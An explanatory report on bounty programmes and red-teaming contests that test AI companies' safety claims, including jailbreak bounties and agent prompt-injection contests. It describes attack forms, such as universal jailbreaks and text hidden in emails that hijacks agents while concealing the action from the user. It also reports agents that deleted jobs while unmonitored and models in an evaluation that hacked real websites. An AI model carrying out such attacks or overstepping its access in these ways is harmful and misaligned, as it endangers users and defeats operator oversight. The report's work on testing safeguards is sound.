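# Paying outsiders to find failures in deployed AI safety claims

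## Safety claims and the ways to pay for checking them

Companies that sell access to AI models publish safety claims about them, such as that a model refuses to help with weapons or that a filter reads every conversation and stops the dangerous ones. Customers, regulators and the public rely on these claims but mostly cannot check them. One response, which comes from computer security, is to pay people outside the company's testing teams to find cases where a claim is wrong.

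An operator is a company that deploys an AI system and makes statements about it. A safeguard is a measure against harm from a deployed model, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, checking user accounts or monitoring use. A safety claim is an operator's statement that a deployed system has a certain safeguard, or that the safeguard works to a stated degree. "We take safety seriously" is not a safety claim, because no finding could show it to be false. A finder is a person or team that looks for a failure and reports it in the hope of payment.

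### What operators claim

Some claims are measurements. In early 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published test results for filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are inputs that try to make a model give help its safeguards should block. Against an unguarded Claude model, 86% of them succeeded. With the filters on, 4.4% did, so the filters and the model together stopped more than 95%. That figure applies only to one set of attempts against one model at one date. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden requests, would be a serious failure, but finding one would not contradict the 95% figure.

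Other claims describe a process. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its generally released models ship with classifiers, and that it has extended offline monitoring (reviewing records after the event) to most internal use of its frontier models as agents. Such a claim is true if the process runs, however much it misses. Counts don't fit neatly into either category. For example, Anthropic says it sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US clearinghouse for them in the first half of 2026. That count is good evidence that the screening runs, but nobody can calculate a block rate from it without an estimate of how much the screening missed.

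Outsiders can also check commitments in published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it expected to publish such a report every three to six months. The next one came out in August, so anyone could check the timing. Commitments are weaker than measurements in one respect, because the operator can rewrite them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company had narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons, and predicted that a laboratory whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would modify the threshold. To show that a commitment was broken, a finder needs the text that was in force on the day of the breach.

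### How a safeguard stops working

A safety claim can be false when the operator makes it, or become false later. A degraded safeguard is one that once worked as claimed but no longer does, because the system, its settings or the attacks on it have changed.

The most obvious reason a safety claim stops being true is a model update. Operators replace models often, and nobody can be sure that a refusal rate measured on one version holds for the next without measuring again. A filter tuned to the old model's writing may also miss content it should catch in the new model's answers.

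Operators also loosen filters, often for good reasons, since a strict filter turns away legitimate scientists. Anthropic has said that its Fable 5 model routes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, and that the company wants to give professional biologists fuller access. Each time an operator changes which requests are restricted, or for whom, an older claim about what the safeguard covers may become outdated without anyone noticing.

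A safeguard may also work well where it runs but not run everywhere. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that Claude reaches users in several families, versions and modes, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. The safeguard could be missing from any new route.

Anthropic first deployed models with filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models this way, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The internal setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so reviewers had no record to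 look at. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used a model to check every human turn from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the system). Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The safeguard had never worked on that route, so strictly speaking it had not degraded. The February Risk Report listed real-time filters among Anthropic's protections but did not consider the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and said the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar gaps exist.

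New attacks make a safeguard less effective even if the operator changes nothing. A filter that stopped every method known in March may fail against one published in June, which is why Anthropic's February report included plans to keep searching for new universal jailbreaks.

Lapses in monitoring are the hardest to see from outside. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the blog ai.rud.is highlighted a case in which AI agents ran inside Anthropic without monitoring, and staff noticed only after one of them had deleted a large number of jobs. Mowshowitz raised a more awkward case, an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at its competitor OpenAI prompted a retrospective review, though a claim that it monitored its models may have been true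 the whole time.

### Who can test a claim

Whether payment can expose a false claim depends first on who is in a position to test it.

Anyone with an account can test whether a public model refuses a forbidden request, or whether a filter stops a known jailbreak. The work takes patience and some skill, and the model's answer is the evidence. The law restricts some of these tests. For example, possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the tester's purpose. Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting systems and list the lack of guidance for such cases among five recurring problems.

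Checking other claims requires special access to a model before release, to a version with reduced safeguards, or to an account the operator has exempted from a filter. Only testers with such access can tell how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much from the model's training. The contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms had this kind of access by accident. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and any of them could in principle have seen a model answer something the filters should have stopped, but they had no particular reason to look for such failures.

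Neither group can check claims about what happens inside the company. Only staff, or people who are shown the company's internal data, can check whether logging is on, whether anyone reads the alerts, or how fast the company's own research is going. The speed of research became a test case in 2026.

Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Doubling matters because the company's policy, in force since July, sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, provided that AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version of the report, and Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* how it differed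 from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

So the public sentence understated the acceleration, mainly by leaving out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

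An outsider probably could not have shown that the figure itself misleads, because that took internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the public models alone leave room to argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are added to the same graph. Outsiders can still show that the evidence is thin. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and too coarse a set of questions.

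Even then, the public got a verdict without most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, discloses that Anthropic redacted this evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up. METR had access because Anthropic consented, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Any scheme that pays for findings about internal facts has to find a way to work without that consent.

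### Four ways to pay

Paying for failures is older than the AI industry. Netscape offered rewards in 1995 to people who found bugs in a test version of its web browser, and large software companies later made such offers routine. Proposals to pay for exploits of AI systems followed in 2018. A report by 59 authors in 2020 extended the idea from security holes to bias and safety, and Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) took up this broader version in the journal *Science*, in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. Part of their argument was that software vendors and outside researchers had begun as antagonists, and bounties gave the researchers money and the vendors time to fix a flaw before the public heard of it. Twitter had tried a version in July 2021, offering rewards to people who could show bias in the algorithm that cropped its users' pictures.

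A bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay for each qualifying failure reported. Usually the operator writes the rules, decides which reports qualify and pays. The results can also be used to support the claim that the bounty is testing. In the February report, for example, Anthropic describes its filters as "assessed via bug bounties and other red teaming".

A prize contest has a fixed prize fund, which the organisers divide by rank or by first success. The sponsor knows the cost in advance, and many people attack the same systems in the same few weeks. Finders take a bigger risk than with a bounty, because a real failure may earn nothing if others found more failures or found that one first.

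A whistleblower reward goes to a person whose information leads to enforcement, and is usually a share of the penalty an agency collects. The operator has no say in whether the finder gets paid, and people who can see the internal facts have the best chance of earning the reward. However, the reward is available only if somebody has broken a law and an agency chooses to act on it, and a safeguard can fail badly without either happening.

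In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of any money recovered. The relator can start the case without waiting for an agency to act. However, qui tam covers fewer false claims because the falsehood must affect the government's money. A suit could qualify, for example, if a department bought an AI system because of a false claim about its safeguards.

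All four schemes follow much the same steps, though the order varies. Someone searches for a failure and reports it. The report then goes through triage, which checks whether it is real, new and serious. Judges do this in a contest, and a court ultimately does it in a lawsuit. The finder is then paid, and the operator either repairs the failure or is penalized. In a bounty, the operator may pay before repairing anything, whereas the two legal schemes must collect money from the operator before anyone gets a share. Public disclosure, if it happens, comes last.

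Problems with reports can begin well before triage. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports and nine allowed public disclosure. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and the access channel, but most forms ask only for the model's name. This is a serious omission when the flaw is a degraded safeguard, because often the whole finding is that the safeguard is weaker in a particular version and channel.

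### When a search is worth the finder's time

A finder who works for money will search if

*p* × *R* > *c* + *w*

where *p* is the chance of a paid finding, *R* the reward, *c* the cost of searching and *w* the value of the other work the finder gives up.

An operator can attract or deter finders without changing the advertised reward. Suppose a bounty pays $20,000. A finder expects to spend 40 hours on the search, could earn $60 an hour elsewhere, and needs $200 for accounts and computing, so the search costs the finder $2,600. The finder has a 20% chance of discovering a failure, and the operator accepts half of such reports, rejecting the others as duplicates or as outside the rules. The chance of payment is therefore 10% and the expected payment is $2,000, so the finder does something else. If the operator writes clearer rules and accepts 70% of real failures, the chance of payment rises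 to 14% and the expected payment to $2,800, which makes the search worthwhile. Raising the reward to $28,000 under the old rules would have the same effect.

The condition leaves out people who look for failures for reasons other than money. When Avin and colleagues wrote in 2021, much of what the public knew about harms from AI came from academics and investigative journalists. The condition also treats $2,000 on average as equal to a guaranteed $2,000, but someone with rent to pay may prefer the guarantee.

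The terms take quite different values for an employee. Someone who already knows that the monitoring is off needs to do almost no searching and may have a good chance of proving it. The deterrent to reporting is *w*, which now includes losing the job and possibly the next one in the same small industry.

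## Company bounties for breaking a model's safeguards

Company bounties for failures in AI safeguards are recent. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, though Anthropic was already rewarding invited researchers for finding problems in its released models. Anthropic and OpenAI now both pay for certain jailbreaks. OpenAI's biology bounty is the easiest to analyze because its terms are short and anyone can compare successive versions.

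### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) covered a model that was already on sale. People applied between 25 August and 15 September 2025, and OpenAI also invited biology red-teamers from a vetted list. Those it accepted joined a separate platform, where testing began on 16 September. Participants had to write a single prompt that, in a chat with no earlier messages, got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions it was supposed to refuse, without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

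OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first participant to get all ten answers with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial successes. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communication with the company.

These terms define failure narrowly. OpenAI decides whether and how much to pay for a prompt that gets only nine of the ten answers, or one that gets all ten but triggers the moderation. The latter would still show that the model's refusal training had failed and that only the moderation was working.

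A shorter list of equally hard questions is also easier to clear. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would get through ten questions about 11% of the time and five questions about 33% of the time. Real chances aren't independent, since a prompt that beats the safeguards once will probably do so again, so the true gap is likely to be smaller.

OpenAI shortened the list to five in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 but dropped the $10,000 award for using several prompts. The program covered only Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent, so someone who could break GPT-5.5 on the ChatGPT website but not in Codex Desktop could not earn a reward.

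In July OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of either GPT-5.5 or the newer GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. For the search to be worthwhile, a finder whose time and expenses come to $2,600 needed a 10.4% chance of payment under the old reward and needs a 5.2% chance under the new one.

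The change from a campaign to a standing programme may matter more for catching degraded safeguards than the money does. A campaign tests a safeguard for a few weeks, whereas finders in a standing programme can report a failure whenever an update causes one. But OpenAI also removed GPT-5.5 from scope on 27 July, after which the programme no longer rewarded anyone for finding failures in that model's safeguards.

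Because of the non-disclosure agreement, the public depends on OpenAI to learn whether anyone has won. Even if OpenAI confirmed that no one had won, the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried and for how long.

### Anthropic's tests before release

Anthropic has published more of its results, but most come from safeguards that no customer was using yet. In August 2024 the company offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not deployed. The announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, defined a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

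Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty program in which participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the company's filters, using any method they liked to get answers to ten forbidden queries. Anthropic counted 183 participants as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the filters at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Nobody found a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten.

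The prototype also refused too many harmless queries and used a lot of computing power, so it might not have been practical to deploy. Anthropic built a lighter version and let anyone attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

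The lighter filters held for five days, and four entrants got past them in the last two. HackerOne, the bounty platform that ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that one entrant used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised $30,000 but paid $55,000 so that all four received something.

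The 339 participants who passed at least one question held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, so the prizes came to roughly $15 an hour. Anthropic also counted all 13,960 users who tried the demo. They spent over 10,000 hours in total, which brings the figure below $6 an hour. Curiosity and reputation probably attracted people more than money did.

The two tests drew similar amounts of serious effort and had different results, but they aren't directly comparable. In the public challenge, an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the weaknesses. Even so, the challenge showed within a week that the prototype's clean record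 did not extend to the filters Anthropic meant to release.

Anthropic (2025) ran a third round in May 2025, which closed on 18 May. It offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again before deploying the filter.

Anthropic reports that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts on the next generation of filters turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, or 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries. That rate is one discovery divided by the number of attempts, so its value as evidence depends heavily on how varied the attempts were. A tester who sends the same idea a thousand times with small changes lowers the rate but adds very little evidence that the filters work.

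Anthropic ran two more bounties before it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, both on the safeguards against cyberattacks. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives the results from the system card, the document of test results published with the model. The public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. The private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

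The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the final version without a bounty. Within a few hours it found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it could get the model to take some harmful steps as an agent, but never to finish a long attack. The institute warned that these times do not measure how robust the safeguards are, because the testing window was short and its methods needed adapting. The results still suggest that testers' skill matters at least as much as the hours they spend.

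### Bounties on deployed Claude models

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic moved the researchers from its third round to a new invite-only bounty on Claude Opus 4, which it had just released. The company was now paying for failures in filters that customers relied on. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public sites, but did not promise to pay for them. The top reward for a new jailbreak on biological questions has since risen to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Participants still need an invitation or a successful application, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

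The most consequential finding about a Claude safeguard in 2026 came from outside these programmes. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government responded by placing export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

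Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and the company had been blocking such requests only as a precaution. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in the deployed model, but the announcement did not name a reward.

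Anthropic has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating the severity of reported jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A report scores points for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

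This is a reasonable way to decide what to repair first, but it measures danger, and a safety claim can be false even when the failure isn't very dangerous. Anthropic says it intends Fable 5's filters to block all requests to develop ransomware. Someone who got the model to write ransomware no better than what criminals can already download would have shown that the safeguard failed, but could still score zero.

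In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a blog post for 0DIN, an independent programme that accepts jailbreaks, Hall (2026) wrote that 11 methods 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 on launch day. The same testing had found 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such numbers. A count also doesn't show how much harm each method would allow, so the 11 are compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. They would be harder to reconcile with a broader claim, such as that the model resists known attacks.

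### OpenAI's public bounty and the 50% rule

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but aren't ordinary security holes (OpenAI, 2026). Much of it concerns agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of someone else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. It also pays for reports of its own agents performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or taking other actions that could plausibly cause material harm. The remaining categories are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban.

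To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time. This rule excludes flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would do a lot of damage. For example, an injection that works 10% of the time falls far short of the threshold, but an attacker who places it where 1,000 agents will read it takes control of about 100 of them.

It is hard to tell whether an attack meets the success threshold. An attack that works half the time will succeed fewer than five times in ten tries about 38% of the time, and OpenAI did not set a number of tries in its announcement. The rules on the bounty's own page, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post, are less strict than those in the announcement. OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher can show that the result was not a one-off.

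OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks. The exclusion covers much more than the uncontroversial examples OpenAI gives, which are a model using rude language or repeating information that a search engine would easily find. Someone with a reliable jailbreak for planning a fraud, for example, would have to wait for a private campaign on that subject, or hope to qualify under a clause that lets OpenAI consider, case by case, flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

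### Google, Meta and xAI

Google makes the same distinction. Under the 2026 rules summarized in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it pays when its AI products take harmful actions, leak a user's data or help with convincing phishing, and when someone steals a model's parameters. It does not pay for hallucinations or for getting a model to produce content that breaks Google's policies. Rewards go up to $20,000 and depend on both the flaw and the product, so a failure in Google Search earns more than the same failure in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant.

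The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Meta paid for privacy and security flaws, such as methods for extracting a model's training data. xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had no programme of this kind. OpenAI had offered researchers early access to its models for safety testing but had announced no payments. It launched jailbreak bounties soon afterwards, so Meta and xAI may also have changed their policies since the comparison.

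When a company offers no bounty for jailbreaks, outsiders who test its model's refusals do so at their own expense. The lack of a bounty doesn't mean the company's safety claims are false.

### Few awards and little explanation

The most concrete criticism of these programmes concerns OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, the programme's page in 2026 showed six rewarded vulnerabilities in total and an average payout of $250, the minimum, over the previous three months. The post counts from July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public programme only in March 2026, so most outsiders had much less time to submit reports than the July date implies.

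A $250 bounty covers about four hours of work for someone who could earn $60 an hour elsewhere, if OpenAI is certain to accept the report. If it accepts only half of such reports, the bounty covers about two hours on average. Few people could find a new way to hijack an agent, test it repeatedly and write it up in that time.

The post offers three explanations for the low count: OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, too few people knew about the bounty, or OpenAI interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. It considers the first most likely. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Knowing the total number of submissions would help a good deal. Six awards from ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone was looking, while six from 5,000 would suggest either strict rules or many worthless reports.

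The author's remedies include publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, lowering or dropping the reproducibility threshold, and giving people without credentials a way to earn entry to the private programmes. Publishing examples would probably be the cheapest, and it would help finders estimate their chance of payment before they start.

People who find a jailbreak outside the private programmes may receive neither payment nor a reply. As of May 2026, the rules of Anthropic's public security bounty exclude jailbreaks and harmful content. The company asks people to email these to it instead, and the rules mention no reward. In July a researcher working with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described seven jailbreaks for large language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

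The researcher reports trying one of the two again, with exactly the same prompts, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, and says it still worked. The researcher also complains that Anthropic did not reply to the reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item based on an article in IEEE Spectrum, retells this account. If the account is right, either the repair never worked or a later change undid it. Either way, customers would have been equally exposed, and a status of "resolved" would itself have been a false safety claim.

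### Why operators vet finders and keep results secret

Operators have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A finder who wins a biology bounty has obtained answers that the operator thinks nobody should have, so it makes sense to know who that person is. Anthropic gave a more practical reason in 2024, saying that a small invited group would let it refine its process and send people timely feedback. When it ran a public challenge with open entry a few months later, 13,960 people tried and only 339 (about 2.4%) passed at least one question.

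The same challenge weakens the case for vetting participants, because an automated grader handled most of the submissions. Anthropic found that the grader refused to assess about 1% of them, and that rerunning it with improvements would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. Open entry is manageable when the questions are fixed and a machine can score the answers, at least if leaked answers from the model would not be very dangerous. It would be much harder to justify if it meant running the strongest current models without their usual monitoring.

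Secrecy has a similar justification, because a universal jailbreak is dangerous until the operator has repaired the safeguard, and publishing it early makes it available to everyone. This is a reason to withhold the method, but not how many people tried, how long they spent or how many succeeded. Anthropic published all of these in 2025, along with the winners' names. A non-disclosure agreement covering every finding and message goes well beyond what safety requires and would let an operator hide a bad result.

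OpenAI says it leaves jailbreaks out of its public bounties because content problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". This reason has some merit, since a company can usually patch a software bug, while a jailbreak may exploit something general about how the model responds. The Fable 5 episode supports both sides. Anthropic produced a targeted fix within weeks, but it covered one technique and made the product worse for programmers. A report can be worth paying for even if nobody can fix the problem, because customers and regulators would still learn that a claim was wrong, but the company itself has much less reason to pay for that information.

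### Claims that nobody earns money by testing

Almost all the bounty money for jailbreaks goes to universal ones, so the bounties barely test the measurements that operators publish. If the block rate of Anthropic's early filters fell from over 95% to 80%, someone would have to run thousands of attempts to show it, and no programme described here pays for measuring a block rate.

The jailbreak bounties also concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where the safeguards are strongest. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every leading model it tested, but that those against biological misuse took about five hours to break, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Operators have good reasons to spend more on preventing catastrophes. But the claims that matter to a parent or a school may be about self-harm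 or sexual content, and anyone who breaks those safeguards has almost nowhere to sell the result.

Fable 5 shows why such claims need checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) discloses that the model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that parts of child safety had room for improvement. The company says it largely dealt with both by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model on claude.ai. Developers who use the model through the API write their own instructions, so the change may not protect their users. Anyone with an account could compare the model's responses on claude.ai and through the API, but none of Anthropic's bounties described here pays for this.

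A jailbreak bounty cannot test claims about a company's internal processes. When Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms, even a large bounty on the public product would not have revealed this.

Bounties that require novel attacks are least suited to finding safeguards that have degraded. Anthropic's 2024 programme paid for "novel" universal jailbreaks, and its current biology bounty, according to the forum post, still asks for new techniques. This requirement makes sense for a company that wants to learn about attacks it hasn't seen. But the usual sign of a degraded safeguard is that an old attack works again, and someone who discovers this by rerunning last year's jailbreaks after a model update would not meet the requirement.

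## Prize contests for red-teaming

A prize contest has a deadline and a fixed fund, so entrants can't know in advance what a finding will earn, because that depends on what everyone else finds. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge of February 2025 fell somewhere between a bounty and a contest. It offered prizes for the first to finish, and the company later increased them.

Contests also tend to cover several companies' models at once, so they can compare operators in a way that no single company's bounty can.

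### Paying by rank, by success or for being first

Suppose a sponsor has $20,000 to give away. Three experts could each find 40 failures in a 40-hour week, and won't work for less than $60 an hour. A hundred casual entrants could each find two failures in a four-hour evening, and would accept $25 an hour.

If the sponsor divides the money equally among the failures found, everyone enters. Together they find 320 failures worth $62.50 each, so an expert earns $62.50 an hour and a casual entrant about $31. If all the money goes to whoever finds the most, the casual entrants have no chance of winning and don't enter. Each of the three experts then has a one-in-three chance of $20,000, or $6,667 on average, which justifies up to 111 hours of work. The sponsor therefore gets at most 333 hours of work with the single prize, compared with 520 hours from 103 people with the equal split.

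The better rule depends on what the sponsor wants to find. A hundred beginners will probably find more of the failures that ordinary users run into, while an expert with weeks to spend is more likely to find one that is hard to find. But neither rule pays more for hard failures, so entrants have good reason to look for easy ones first.

One remedy is to give more points for harder levels. Microsoft did this in a contest that tested specific defences against prompt injection between December 2024 and February 2025, as described in the Microsoft Security Response Center's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Microsoft broke ties among the top four teams by how early, on average, each team had first solved its levels.

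Paying for the first success mainly rewards speed. An entrant's account of a 2024 contest, *Gray Swan AI*, describes everyone racing to break as many models as possible because each first break carried a prize. First-success prizes also give anyone with a working jailbreak a reason to withhold it until the contest opens.

### The 2025 contest against AI agents

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, a platform for public red-teaming contests. It also sells testing and monitoring to AI companies. Gray Swan reports that its first contest, in September and October 2024, drew 631 participants and about 100,000 jailbreak attempts on 25 models, for $40,000 in prizes.

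The contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes 44 simulated situations in which an agent had rules to follow and tools to use. Entrants tried to make the agent break a specific rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records or selling insulin above the legal price. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

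The institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the $171,800 fund. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided it in five ways, where a "break" is a success at one target behaviour on one model:

| What earned money | Amount | How Gray Swan divided it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by number of breaks | $86,000 | Top 40 or 60 in the early waves, top 100 overall |
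| Each break | $45,000 | Equal shares of three $15,000 pools |
| First to achieve every break in a wave on one model | $25,800 | $300 each time |
| Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused | $10,000 | $500 to each of the top 20 |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | $100 to each of the first 50 |

The mixture gave both experts and beginners a reason to enter. Paying for wrongful refusals is unusual but sensible, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Entrants earned nothing for breaking the same behaviour on the same model a second time, which discouraged repeat submissions.

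Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people, about 8% of entrants, won money. The top ten together took $53,712, nearly a third of the fund. The fourth-placed entrant earned the most, presumably by collecting more from the other prizes, with $9,262 compared with the winner's $7,332. The fund averaged less than $3 for each of the 62,000 successes.

The top five contestants all finished with exactly 924 breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 44 behaviours times 21 models, they had probably broken every model on every behaviour. Break counts therefore couldn't distinguish the best contestants by skill, and a larger prize for first place would have encouraged faster work rather than deeper work.

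Counting successes cheaply requires automated judges, and these made mistakes. Entrants could appeal only rejections, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute. Some accepted entries met a test's literal criteria without showing the behaviour it was meant to detect. For example, one test required an agent to write in French against its instructions, and an entrant passed by getting it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. The count of 62,000 successes therefore includes some false ones. The researchers filtered the attacks with a stricter judge before reusing any.

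### Later rounds and the 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan has since held smaller, more specialised contests. It lists one on attacks through images, which paid out $60,000, and one on dangerous reasoning, which paid out $20,000. Its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 in cash and other prizes for using coding agents to get into computer networks.

The best-documented of the later rounds was a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its reply to the user. The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack.

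Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest.

The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes, so open entry mattered less than it might seem. A sponsor who pays for a public contest is mostly buying the work of a few dozen people, though they would have been hard to identify beforehand. For example, the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

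Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to do this work. Fooling a chatbot takes patience and skill with words, but attacking an agent takes much more technical skill. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them. The company now offers beginners' challenges between contests, as well as training certificates and a route into paid testing.

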